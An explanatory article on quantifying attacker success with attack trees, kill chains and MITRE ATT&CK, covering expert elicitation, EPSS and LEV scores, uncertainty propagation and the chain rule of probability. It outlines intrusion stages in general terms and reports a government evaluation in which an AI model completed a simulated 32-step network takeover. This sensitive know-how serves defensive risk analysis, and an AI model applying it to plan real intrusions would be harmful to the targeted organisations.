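# Probabilistic attack trees and kill-chain models of attacker success

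## Attack trees, kill chains and the question they answer

Attack trees and kill chains both divide a computer intrusion into smaller steps. Security engineers use them to plan defences, and some also use them to estimate the probability that a given attacker will reach a given goal against a given system.

All three parts of the question matter. A student and a foreign intelligence service have different chances of success against the same bank, and the service may find it easy to read one clerk's mail but very hard to move money. In *Attack Trees*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) complained that the word "security" has no meaning unless one also asks "Secure from whom?" or "Secure for how long?"

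Counting past attacks seldom gives the answer, because most organisations have suffered few serious intrusions, or none that they know of, and the next attacker may have little in common with the last. So engineers split the intrusion into steps that somebody knows something about, give each step a probability and combine the probabilities. An attack tree is a diagram that breaks the attacker's goal into subgoals, and those into further subgoals, down to basic steps, which are attacker actions that the analyst does not break down further. A kill chain is a fixed series of stages, each of which must succeed. Both ideas come from the American military. Attack trees grew out of work on preventing a missile from going off, and kill chains out of work on hitting targets.

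### Fault trees

The attack tree descends from the fault tree, which engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised in 1962 while studying how the launch controls of the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile, might cause an accidental launch. They had no record of accidental launches from which to estimate the probability, but they could test the system's parts and log their failures. So they wrote the accident at the top of the page and worked down through the faults that could cause it until they reached parts with known failure rates. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, written in 1963 for the Minuteman contractors, gave the analysis three purposes: to determine the probability of an inadvertent or faulty launch, to find the failures that contribute too much to that probability, and to recommend corrections.

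A fault tree is built mainly from two kinds of junction, OR gates and AND gates. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a booklet that introduced aircraft engineers to the method, gives a simple rule for choosing between them. If an event would cause the next event up by itself, it goes under an OR gate. Otherwise, the engineer works out which events together would be enough and puts them under an AND gate. For example, a failed antiskid unit alone may not send a landing aircraft off the runway, but it may do so in combination with a slippery surface and a severe crosswind.

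Under the 1963 plan, contractors were to extend the tree down to the level where they could readily substantiate a probability of failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) similarly advises going down to component failures for which data are obtainable. The leaves of a fault tree are therefore chosen because probabilities are available for them.

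Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) recall in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of sending astronauts to the moon and bringing them back. The result discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

### From faults to attackers

The method took about thirty years to reach security. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) dates the first graphical model of attacks to 1991, when Weiss published "threat logic trees", illustrated with an example of gaining administrator privileges on a Unix computer. Amoroso followed in 1994 with "threat trees". The name "attack trees" first appeared in *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology*, by Salter, Saydjari and colleagues (1998). Schneier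 co-wrote that paper, though people often credit him alone.

Attack trees may well have an older, classified history. *Attack Tree Origins*, a web page by the attack-tree software vendor Amenaza, reports that Amoroso first encountered the idea on a project with colleagues from defence and intelligence, and that the US National Security Agency sponsored the working group behind the 1998 paper.

The diagram hardly changed between fault trees and attack trees, but the events at the bottom did. Boeing told its contractors to assume that failures occur at random, which is reasonable for a relay but not for an attacker, who chooses what to try. Salter and colleagues dealt with this by first describing the adversary's resources, access and tolerance for risk. They then asked for countermeasures only against attacks that fit that adversary's means and aims.

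### Schneier's safe

Schneier's 1999 article in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* starts with a physical example, in which the attacker's goal is to open a safe. Below the goal are four alternatives: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Learning the combination divides into finding it written down and getting it from the owner, for example by bribery or eavesdropping.

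Nearly all of these junctions are OR nodes, where the attacker reaches the subgoal if at least one branch succeeds. The exception is eavesdropping, an AND node, where every branch must succeed. The attacker must both listen in on the conversation and get the owner to say the combination.

Schneier then assigns values to the basic steps and uses them to calculate the values of the nodes above. He first marks each step as possible or impossible. An OR node is possible if any of its children is possible, and an AND node is possible only if all of its children are. In his sample tree, the only possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner.

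Then he replaces the marks with costs. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, since the attacker needs only one, and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs. If the contents of the safe are worth $100,000, the defender can ignore any attack that costs more than that. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owners raise that person's pay so that the bribe would have to be $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises by only $40,000, to $60,000, because it is then cheaper to hire thugs to threaten that person.

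Schneier also suggests comparing attacks by their probability of success, which he lists as another value a node could carry, along with the likelihood that an attacker will try the attack. These two values are easy to confuse but should be kept separate, since attackers may not try an attack even if it would surely work. Schneier gives no rule for combining either value up the tree. This gap matters because, according to Kordy and colleagues, the simple bottom-up procedure works for attributes such as cost, time and skill, but for probability an analyst has to add assumptions, for example that all the basic steps are independent, or use a different method.

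Schneier says the method also needs knowledge of the attacker, because organised criminals will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison, while a graduate student probing a system will not usually bribe anyone. It needs a complete list of branches too. He recommends handing the tree to someone else to add what is missing, over several months if necessary, but concedes that there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack. A forgotten branch under an OR node makes the system look safer than it is, however accurate the other numbers are.

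An attack tree can also contain other attack trees. Schneier's tree for reading a message sent from one computer to another includes, as branches, a whole tree for the e-mail encryption program PGP and the whole tree for the safe. An analyst working on the larger tree needs only the value at the root of each smaller one, and so can treat the root of another analyst's tree as a basic step.

### The kill chain

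Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, came at intrusions from another side. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* they took the term "kill chain" from American targeting doctrine, where it covers six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The military speaks of a chain because a deficiency at any one point interrupts the whole process. For the side doing the targeting this is a worry. Hutchins and colleagues turned it into good news, since in their version the chain belongs to the enemy. It has seven stages:

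1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: the attacker prepares a malicious file.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target's environment.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs, usually through a software flaw, sometimes through a deceived user.
5. Installation: the code leaves behind a program that keeps access open.
6. Command and control: that program makes contact with the attacker, who can now work inside the network by hand.
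7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the intrusion was for, typically copying data out.

The attacker has to get through every stage, so one effective defence at any stage stops the intrusion. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with a case from March 2009, when Lockheed Martin saw three intrusion attempts within three weeks and traced them to a common campaign. The third attempt used a software flaw that neither the vendor nor the defenders had known about, but it failed because the attacker had reused pieces of the earlier attempts and the defenders recognised them.

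They then argue that such attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders. Three attempts against one well-staffed company are weak evidence for that claim, especially as an intrusion that nobody noticed could not have appeared in the case study. They also don't assign a probability to any stage. They wanted to help analysts decide where to place defences, and the case study is good enough for that purpose.

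Logically, a kill chain is a simple attack tree with no OR nodes. Its root is the attacker's objective, an AND node with the seven stages as its leaves.

The only extra feature is the order, which an ordinary AND node does not require. Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019), in the survey *Beyond 2014*, describe a "sequential" AND for steps that must follow one another. They note that Schneier's own examples often imply an order without marking it. For example, an attacker has to get to a hard drive before reading a file on it. Order makes a large difference to how long an attack takes, because steps done in parallel take as long as the slowest one, while steps done in sequence take the sum of their times. In both cases, the attack succeeds only if every step works.

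A single stage of a kill chain can still contain alternatives. Lockheed Martin observed that e-mail attachments, websites and USB drives were the three most common delivery methods among the most capable attackers between 2004 and 2010. An attack tree would show these as branches of an OR node. A kill chain is therefore the upper part of an attack tree whose lower branches the analyst has not drawn, and the probability of "delivery" has to cover every route by which delivery could happen.

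### MITRE ATT&CK

Analysts who want those lower branches now mostly go to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It lists attackers' aims ("tactics") and the methods of achieving each one ("techniques"). The tactics include credential access, which MITRE describes as trying to steal account names and passwords, and lateral movement, which means moving through the victim's environment.

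Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, place the catalogue between the kill chain and databases of software flaws in level of detail. They find the kill chain useful for describing an attacker's broad aims but too coarse to show individual actions and the defences that match them. The databases give plenty of detail but little about what an attacker would use it for. The first public release, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics, while MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part that covers company networks.

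In tree terms, a tactic resembles a subgoal, and its techniques resemble the branches of an OR node. ATT&CK has no equivalent of an AND node, so an analyst has to specify which tactics a given attack needs.

The entries also lack probabilities. Strom and colleagues draw them largely from public reports of incidents, and they acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. An entry is therefore good evidence that attackers have used a technique, but almost no evidence of how often it fails. The division into tactics also changes. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that the curators split the tactic "defense evasion" into "stealth" and "defense impairment" in April 2026. Any analyst who had given each tactic one probability then needed an extra one, even though the split did not change how anyone attacks.

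### Three notions from probability

Putting numbers on any of these diagrams takes a little probability theory, and a few servers are enough to explain it.

A *probability* is a number from 0, for something that cannot happen, to 1, for something certain. If two of a company's ten servers lack a security update, an attacker who picks a server at random picks one of those two with probability 2/10, or 0.2.

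A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Suppose the ten servers are split evenly between an old room and a new room, and both neglected servers are in the old room. Given that the attacker picked a server in the old room, the probability of hitting a neglected one is 2/5, or 0.4. Given that the attacker picked one in the new room, the probability is 0.

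*Independence* means that knowing the outcome of one event does not change the probability of another. If one of the neglected servers were moved to the new room, so that each room had one among its five, the probability would be 1/5, or 0.2, in either room, the same as when the room is unknown.

Fault trees included conditional probabilities early on. Boeing's booklet represents them with a third gate, called INHIBIT. Its example is a steering malfunction that pulls an aircraft sideways during take-off. The aircraft leaves the runway only if the pull exceeds what its controls can correct, so the engineer needs the probability of that much pull given the malfunction. Intrusions involve many such conditions. For example, an attacker can install software on a machine only after reaching it.

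### A database theft

Suppose an attacker wants to steal a company's customer database. The attacker needs three things: a foothold, meaning control of a machine inside the company's network; access to the database; and a way to copy the data out without being stopped. The attacker can get the foothold in two ways, by phishing (tricking an employee with a fraudulent message) or by exploiting a vulnerable server. Access can also come in two ways, through an administrator password found somewhere in the network or through faulty security settings on the database.

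```
Steal the database (AND)
├── Gain a foothold (OR)
│   ├── Phishing                        0.3
│   └── Vulnerable server               0.2
├── Get access to the database (OR)
│   ├── Found administrator password    0.5
│   └── Misconfigured database          0.2
└── Copy the data out                   0.5
```

The numbers are invented. Each one is the probability that the basic step succeeds if the attacker tries it.

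Four sets of basic steps lead to the goal. Each contains one of the two ways in, one of the two ways to the database, and the copying step. Wideł and colleagues call such a set an "attack vector". A kill chain for the same theft would have three stages with one number each, so somebody would first have to reduce the two ways in to one number and do the same for the two ways to the database.

Multiplication gives the probability for the AND node, and a slightly longer rule gives it for the OR nodes. In their simplest form, both rules assume the steps are independent, but the diagram doesn't show whether they are. An attacker who phished an administrator may already have the password, while one who came in through a forgotten server may still be far from getting it.

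## What the probability of a single attack step means and where it comes from

The database-theft tree gives phishing a probability of 0.3 if the attacker tries it, but it doesn't define a try. One try could be a single message, a campaign of messages to many employees, or a year of campaigns. Suppose the attacker runs two campaigns a year against the company, and each campaign sends one message to each of the same ten employees. The chance that phishing produces at least one foothold during the year then depends on what the 0.3 refers to:

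| What 0.3 refers to | Chance of a foothold within the year |
|---|---|
| One message | 0.999 |
| One employee, over the year | 0.97 |
| One campaign | 0.51 |
| The whole year | 0.3 |

In the first row, each message fails with probability 0.7, so all twenty fail with probability 0.7 to the power of 20, or about 0.0008, and at least one succeeds with probability of about 0.9992. The next two rows apply the same rule to ten employees and two campaigns. All three calculations assume independence.

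It is also unclear whether the number assumes that an attack happens. Suppose there is an even chance that the attacker will target this company this year. If the yearly 0.3 is conditional on an attack, the chance of a foothold is 0.15. If the 0.3 already accounts for the chance that the attacker won't try, the chance of a foothold is 0.3, and an attack succeeds with probability 0.6. Schneier distinguishes the likelihood of an attempt from the probability of its success, but a single number on a leaf doesn't show whether it combines the two.

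A probability of 0.3 can be a frequency over many targets or a degree of belief about one. Suppose a hundred companies each face one phishing campaign, and thirty of the campaigns succeed. The companies may all be alike, each with a 0.3 chance of falling for a campaign, or thirty may have careless staff and always fall for one while the other seventy never do. An analyst who knows nothing about a particular company should say 0.3 in both cases. But ten campaigns against that company succeed at least once with probability 0.97 in the first case and only 0.3 in the second. In the second case, a failed first campaign also proves that the company is one of the seventy, whereas in the first case the next campaign still has a 0.3 chance of success.

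A usable leaf value therefore needs a note stating the attacker, the target, what counts as one attempt, the period, and whether the number is conditional on an attempt. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) avoids much of the confusion by separating the number of attackers, how often they attack, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the harm it does. Most of the numbers available to analysts were produced for other purposes and measure something different from what the leaf requires.

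### Asking experts

When nobody has counted attempts and successes, analysts can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for asking specialists for their estimates. It can cover even questions with no track record, such as how much AI helps an attacker at a given step.

Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012), in *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks*, estimated the success rates of attacks that make another machine on the network run the attacker's commands. They combined experts' judgments on 24 scenarios using Cooke's method, which tests each expert on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well. The expected success rate ranged from 15% to 67% for attacks on servers and from 43% to 67% for attacks on client programs, such as web browsers. Experts who do well on the test questions may still be wrong about attacks, so their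 estimates still need to be checked.

Some of the same researchers got a chance to check at Baltic Cyber Shield, an international exercise in which sixteen attackers took on six defending teams of six to ten people each. The virtual networks imitated those of critical infrastructure. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks*, describe a survey that fifteen participants completed before the exercise. Each estimated the probability that their attack on a service on a machine in one of the defenders' networks would succeed if they had a connection to the service and a ready-made exploit (a means of taking advantage of a software flaw).

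The survey's eight scenarios covered every combination of three conditions: whether the attacker could already use the service as a legitimate user, whether the flaw was of high or medium severity, and whether the machine had a common form of memory protection. Average answers ranged from 42.9% to 85.6%. Being a legitimate user made the largest difference, about 28 percentage points, and the respondents thought the memory protection hardly mattered.

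The experts disagreed widely about outsiders, but much less about attackers who were already users. The standard deviation of their answers was between 22 and 30 points for outsiders and between 8 and 15 points for users. Yet they were almost as confident in their answers about outsiders (about 3.2 on a five-point scale) as in those about users (3.4), so an analyst who had asked only one expert would have had no warning of the disagreement.

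In *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2012) then compared the estimates with attacks observed during the exercise. They concluded that experts in general give "fairly inaccurate" advice on questions at this level of abstraction, though a model built from their answers is likely to be better if it weights them by expertise. The test was small, with fifteen respondents and one exercise, and one respondent claimed no security expertise. But unlike most experts, the respondents already knew the network they were asked about, so they had much more information than someone asked about "a typical company" would have.

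A later experiment shows how much the probability depends on the attacker. Holm and Sommestad (2017), in *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, ran ready-made exploits against servers, choosing the exploits from the results of automated vulnerability scans. Eight of 1,223 attempts succeeded (0.7%), all with the same exploit. That is far below even the lowest average in the exercise survey, but the two results are compatible because they describe different attackers. The experiment represents novices who cannot adjust an exploit to its target, while the survey asked security specialists to imagine carrying out the attack themselves. Using either number in a tree without checking that it fits the attacker being modelled could make the estimate wrong by a factor of a hundred.

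### Severity scores and security logs

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of known software flaws from 0 to 10. The score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage would follow. Dividing it by ten therefore does not give a probability of success, which should not depend on the damage.

Severity is also a poor guide to whether anyone will exploit a flaw. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* considers a policy of fixing every flaw that scores 7 or higher, which covers about half of all scored flaws. Only about 6% of those flaws showed exploitation activity in the following 30 days, but dividing their scores by ten would have given each a probability of at least 0.7. Severity also made little difference to the estimated chance that an attempt succeeds. The experts at Baltic Cyber Shield thought that high rather than medium severity raised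 it by only about seven percentage points.

An organisation's own security logs reflect its situation more closely. Allodi and Massacci (2017) estimate the probability of attack using data from an organisation's security operations centre, the team that monitors its systems. Their method estimates the right quantity, but only for untargeted attacks by automatic tools, which they describe as the vast majority of attacks. It leaves out the attacker many attack trees are meant to model, who has chosen a particular company and wants its database.

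### The Exploit Prediction Scoring System

The most widely used probabilities for individual flaws come from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). It gives every publicly listed flaw a daily score, the estimated probability that someone will observe the flaw being exploited somewhere in the next 30 days. The scores come from a machine-learning model trained on exploitation records that a small number of security companies collect with sensors at their customers' sites.

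The prediction period has changed since the system began. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), by Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, reports that the first version predicted exploitation within a year of a flaw's publication. A score of 0.05 over a year indicates a much lower risk than the same score over a month.

In June 2026, Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced the current version, which scores more than 318,000 flaws. On the company's measure of how well the model ranks exploited flaws above the others, version 5 scored 0.633 and its predecessor 0.514, where guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Better ranking helps a security team decide what to fix first, but attack-tree calculations also require accurate probabilities. Halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged but make every leaf probability wrong. Empirical Security says it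 also refined the calibration, meaning how closely the scores match observed frequencies.

Even a well-calibrated EPSS score gives the probability that a flaw will be exploited somewhere in the world, not the probability that an attack on a particular target succeeds, which is what a leaf represents. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of all exploited flaws never reach more than 0.02% of organisations, and that fewer than 5% reach more than one organisation in ten. If a flaw has a score of 0.9 and would reach 0.02% of organisations if exploited, the chance that it reaches a randomly chosen organisation is 0.9 × 0.0002, or about 1 in 5,600.

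The score also counts attempts, whether or not they succeed. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) quotes the EPSS documentation, which defines exploitation activity as evidence that exploitation was "attempted, not that it was successful against a vulnerable target". If scanners across the internet are trying a flaw that every careful company has fixed, its score will be high, but an attack on a careful company will fail. A flaw in an obscure product may have a score near zero because hardly anyone tries it, yet give certain entry to the one attacker who does. The leaf in the database-theft tree represents the probability that the attack will work once the attacker has chosen it, while EPSS mostly estimates the probability that anyone will choose it.

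### NIST's formula for past exploitation

EPSS scores do not take into account whether attackers have already exploited a flaw, because the system's maintainers found that including this information made the model worse at predicting new exploitation. As a result, the scores are too low for flaws already under attack, and the documentation advises users to rely on evidence of exploitation instead wherever they have it.

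Mell and Spring, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed a metric to fill part of this gap. Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) estimates the probability that somebody has observed exploitation of a flaw at some time since it first received an EPSS score. It divides that time into 30-day windows and takes the EPSS score from the first day of each:

```
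LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − e1) × (1 − e2) × ... × (1 − en × d/30)
```

Here e1 to en are the scores, and d is the number of days in the last window, which may be shorter than 30. Each bracket is the chance that a window passes without observed exploitation. The product of the brackets is the chance that every window does, and 1 minus that product is the chance of observed exploitation in at least one window.

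A series of small scores can produce a high LEV. Mell and Spring give the example of a flaw in a WordPress plugin (an add-on for a popular website system) that never scored above 0.16 in any of its twenty windows but has an LEV of 0.70.

The derivation starts with the chance of no exploitation in two windows, which is the chance of none in the first times the conditional probability of none in the second given none in the first. Mell and Spring then replace each conditional probability with one minus the ordinary EPSS score, reasoning that EPSS works as if there had been no earlier exploitation. They acknowledge that the formula could magnify small errors if its independence assumption is wrong.

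The error could be large. Suppose a group of flaws scores 0.05 in each of twenty monthly windows. If each flaw faces an independent 5% risk every month, the formula is right, and about 64% of them will have been exploited by the end. But if attackers use the same 5% of these flaws every month and never touch the rest, as with the thirty careless companies and the seventy careful ones, the correct figure is 5%. The monthly scores would look the same in both cases.

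LEV can be too high, although Mell and Spring present it as a lower bound because EPSS scores are too low for flaws with past exploitation. Each factor in the product concerns a flaw that has not been exploited so far. If past exploitation makes future exploitation more likely, as they argue, then its absence makes future exploitation less likely, and the formula can overestimate. Applied to all 273,979 listed flaws, it gives an expected exploited share of 14.6%, while Cyentia found exploitation activity for about 6%. Mell and Spring warn that the scores for older flaws are less accurate, so the gap may have other causes. For flaws published since February 2022 they get 4.7%, close to the 5% observed in an earlier study.

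LEV's margin of error is unknown, and NIST has asked companies for the data to measure it. Even a perfect LEV would describe past exploitation anywhere in the world, so, like EPSS, it would not give the probability that an attack on a particular target succeeds.

### Counting recorded attacks

EPSS scores only listed flaws, so phishing and other steps that don't depend on one have no score. *How hard can it be?* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2024) takes values for such steps from MITRE ATT&CK's records of attack campaigns. Within each tactic, a technique's value is its share of the recorded uses. If one campaign used technique A to gain access and another used both A and B, there are three recorded uses, so A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3. If a record names a broad technique but not the variant, every known variant is counted once.

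The result is a technique's share of use within its tactic, but the trees treat it as the probability that the technique succeeds. The shares for each tactic add up to 1, so when MITRE records a new technique, the other techniques' shares fall even though none of them has become harder to carry out. A technique that never fails will still get a low value if attackers have many others to choose from.

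Without recorded failures, estimates can also rank techniques in the wrong order. Imagine that attackers try one technique 100 times and succeed 20 times, and try another 10 times and succeed every time. If each technique's probability is estimated as its share of the recorded successes, the first gets 20/30, or 0.67, and the second gets 0.33. Their real success rates are 0.2 and 1. Collecting more records of the same kind would not help, but counting attempts would. Testers can keep such a count when they attack a system with its owner's permission.

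Nicoletti and colleagues are open about this. They say that their values will not in general be real probabilities of success, and they use them only to compare campaigns. To discourage any other reading, they report a "security index", the negative logarithm of the calculated probability, so that a higher index means a less likely campaign. They calculated it for Wocao and Dream Job, two real espionage campaigns, under different assumptions about how many of the recorded techniques the attacker needed:

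| What the attacker needs | Wocao | Dream Job |
|---|---|---|
| One technique per tactic | 24.51 | 26.48 |
| Every main technique, in any one recorded variant | 184.02 | 128.96 |
| Every technique and variant | 317.45 | 192.10 |

An index of 24.51 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 44 billion, and 184.02 to about 1 in 10⁸⁰. Both campaigns took place, so the warning against reading these as probabilities is well founded. The comparison between the campaigns is also unreliable, because it depends on the assumption used. Wocao is more likely if one technique per tactic is enough, but Dream Job is more likely under the other two assumptions. Dream Job is also more likely in the trees that the researchers built by hand, with an index of 180.29 against 207.61 for Wocao.

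Nicoletti and colleagues suggest using the EPSS score for a leaf when the analyst knows which flaw it involves. A tree built this way would mix a technique's share of past use with a forecast of worldwide attempts. Both are numbers between 0 and 1, so the software will combine them without giving an error.

### Carrying uncertainty to the root

Some respondents at Baltic Cyber Shield sensibly asked to give a distribution instead of a single number. Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024), in *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis*, call the lack of accurate leaf values a key bottleneck, because statistics on attackers are hard to get and soon go out of date. If an analyst knows a leaf value only roughly, the root value should be equally rough, and there are three common ways to achieve this.

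The simplest way to express uncertainty about a leaf's probability is to give it an interval. Suppose an attack needs two independent steps, the first with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. Raising the probability of a step never makes the whole attack less likely, so the analyst can calculate the root just twice, once with all the low values and once with all the high ones. The attack's probability then lies between 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Nicoletti and colleagues handle uncertain leaves this way. The method takes little work, but it treats the ends of the interval no differently from the middle, and in a large tree the final interval can become too wide to be useful.

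A fuzzy number gives each possible value of a leaf a degree from 0 to 1, which expresses the analyst's confidence in that value. Suppose the first step's probability is 0.3 with degree 1 or 0.5 with degree 0.4, and the second step's is 0.5 with degree 1 or 0.8 with degree 0.6. Multiplying each pair of values gives a possible result, whose degree is the lower of the pair's two degrees. So 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 has degree 1, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 has degree 0.6, and the two results that use 0.5 for the first step (0.25 and 0.40) have degree 0.4. If several pairs give the same result, the highest degree counts. This way of combining degrees is called Zadeh's extension principle.

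The degrees are not probabilities and need not add up to 1, so an analyst cannot use them to calculate the chance that the true value exceeds 0.2. Dang and colleagues proved that an analyst can work upwards from the leaves, one node at a time, as long as no step appears in more than one branch. They leave the problem open for trees with shared steps.

Random sampling does give such chances. The analyst chooses a probability distribution for each leaf, and a computer draws one value from each, calculates the root's value, and repeats this thousands of times. If every value within the two intervals above is equally likely, nine out of ten results fall between about 0.11 and 0.33. This range is narrower than the full interval of 0.08 to 0.40 because two independent draws seldom both land near the same extreme.

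The errors in two estimates are often not independent. If the same expert supplied both and tends to overrate attackers, both values are too high. When the two draws move together perfectly, nine out of ten results fall between about 0.09 and 0.38, which is most of the full interval. Drawing the values separately therefore understates the uncertainty at the root whenever the estimates share a source, as nearly all of them do in a tree filled in by one team.

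## Steps that must all succeed: multiplying along a chain

To steal the customer database, an attacker has to gain a foothold, get access to the database and copy the data out. Multiplying the probabilities of the three stages gives the chance of completing all of them, even if the stages affect one another, as long as each probability is the chance of success among attacks that completed the earlier stages.

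Imagine a record of 1,000 attempts. In 400 of them the attacker gains a foothold, in 200 of those 400 the attacker also gets into the database, and in 50 of those 200 the data leaves the company. The share of attempts that succeed from end to end is

```
400/1000 × 200/400 × 50/200 = 50/1000 = 0.05
```

Each denominator cancels the numerator before it. The second factor is the success rate among attackers who already have a foothold, and the third is the rate among attackers who have both a foothold and access. The general form is the chain rule of probability:

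```
P(all n stages) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × ...
                  × P(n given 1 to n−1)
```

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability and doesn't require the stages to be independent. It holds for the stages in any order, but only the order in which they happen is much use for estimation. For example, the probability that an attacker gained a foothold, given that they have already stolen the data, is 1, so the analyst learns nothing from it.

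The independence shortcut replaces each factor with the stage's overall success rate, and it usually gives the wrong answer. Suppose one attacker in ten is an expert who gets through every stage, and the other nine fail at every stage. Each of the three stages has an overall success rate of 0.1, so the shortcut gives 0.001, but one attack in ten succeeds. The shortcut can also overestimate success. If the only way to get through stage one sets off an alarm that ruins stage two, both stages may look easy in separate tests although nobody completes the attack.

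In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) define each factor as conditional on success in all earlier phases, and they rightly note that multiplying the factors then requires no further assumption. But they also say that their model neglects correlation between stages. Factors conditional on every earlier success would already include that correlation, so the problem must lie in the numbers they put into the formula, which they chose as illustrations.

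An analyst who knows only each stage's overall success rate can still put limits on the chance that the whole chain succeeds. That chance cannot be higher than the success rate of the least likely stage. *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks* (2025) uses this upper limit as the likelihood itself, which is correct only if every attacker who gets through the hardest stage would also get through all the others. For seven stages that each succeed at a rate of 0.9, the upper limit is 0.9. The lower limit is 0.3, which applies if no attack would fail at more than one stage, so that each stage stops a different tenth of the attacks. If the stages are independent, the chance is 0.48.

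### How fast products shrink

| Success rate at each stage | 3 stages | 7 stages | 32 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.008 | 1 in 4 billion |

The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the success rate per step from the completion rate of the whole chain. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that an intruder can take over in 32 steps. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, had completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. The news site The Decoder later reported 6 of 10 for a newer version of the model. If every step were equally hard, these results would imply success rates of about 0.963 and 0.984 per step, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would be enough to double the completion rate.

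The 0.984 is an average and may not match the success rate of any actual step. A chain of 31 certain steps and one step with a 0.6 chance of success would have the same completion rate. The average also depends on how the analyst divides the chain. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same 32 steps as nine milestones, and a 60% completion rate implies an average of about 0.945 per milestone.

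This causes trouble when experts estimate the probabilities. Splitting a stage into smaller pieces doesn't make an attack harder, so the conditional probabilities of the pieces must multiply to the probability of the stage. If a stage has a probability of 0.5 and the analyst splits it into five equal pieces, each piece needs a probability of about 0.87. An expert who looks at each piece separately may well say 0.7, which seems sensible for a moderately difficult task, and the stage's probability then falls to 0.17. An analyst can therefore make an attack look nearly impossible by describing it in enough detail. Long products are part of the reason Nicoletti and colleagues' trees gave a probability of about 1 in 10⁸⁰ for a campaign that had really happened.

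### Conditioning only on the previous stage

The chain rule asks a lot of experts. To estimate the seventh stage, they have to keep six earlier successes in mind. A common simplification conditions each stage only on the one before it:

```
P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 2) × ... × P(n given n−1)
```

This is exact if no stage can succeed unless all earlier ones did. Success at stage 2 then implies success at stage 1, so "given 2" and "given 1 and 2" describe the same attacks. It is also exact under the Markov property, which holds if the earlier stages carry no further information about the next stage once the analyst knows the latest one succeeded. *ThreatForest* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that draws attack trees, sets the probability of preconditions to 1 and then combines the steps' probabilities along the tree in what it calls a "Markov rollup".

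In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) justify the simplification differently for their models of AI-assisted attacks. They argue that conditioning on the previous stage is enough because the whole attack fails if any stage fails. But the simplification can fail when a stage is necessary for the final goal but not for the next stage.

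Here is an example with three stages, all of them necessary:

1. The attacker logs in to the company's network with an administrator's password. The attacker has the right password with probability 0.5.
2. The attacker prepares an outside server to receive the data. This works with probability 0.5, whether or not the login did.
3. The attacker opens the database, which has the same password.

The attack succeeds if the password is right and the server works, so its probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The simplified formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Its third factor is 0.5 because knowing that the server works doesn't change the probability that the password is right. In the full chain rule, the third factor is 1 because anyone who completed stage 1 must have the right password.

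The error can grow with the length of the chain. Suppose each stage of a seven-stage attack has a 0.5 chance of success. If stages 1, 3, 5 and 7 all depend on one password and the other three are independent, the true probability is 0.0625, but the simplified formula gives 0.008. The formula can also overestimate the probability. If stage 3 of a three-stage attack worked only when stage 1 had failed, the attack could never succeed, but the formula would still give 0.125.

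Now suppose the attacker could prepare the server only from inside the company's network. Success at stage 2 would then mean the password was right, so the third factor would be 1 and the simplified formula would give the correct 0.25. An analyst can therefore check a model by asking whether any stage could succeed after an earlier one had failed.

Multiplying along the chain mostly works for Lockheed Martin's kill chain, because a malicious file has to arrive before it can run, and run before it can install anything. It is less safe for MITRE ATT&CK's tactics. Murray and colleagues note that attackers may skip tactics, repeat them or use them in a different order. They add that the factors in their product need not follow the order of the attack.

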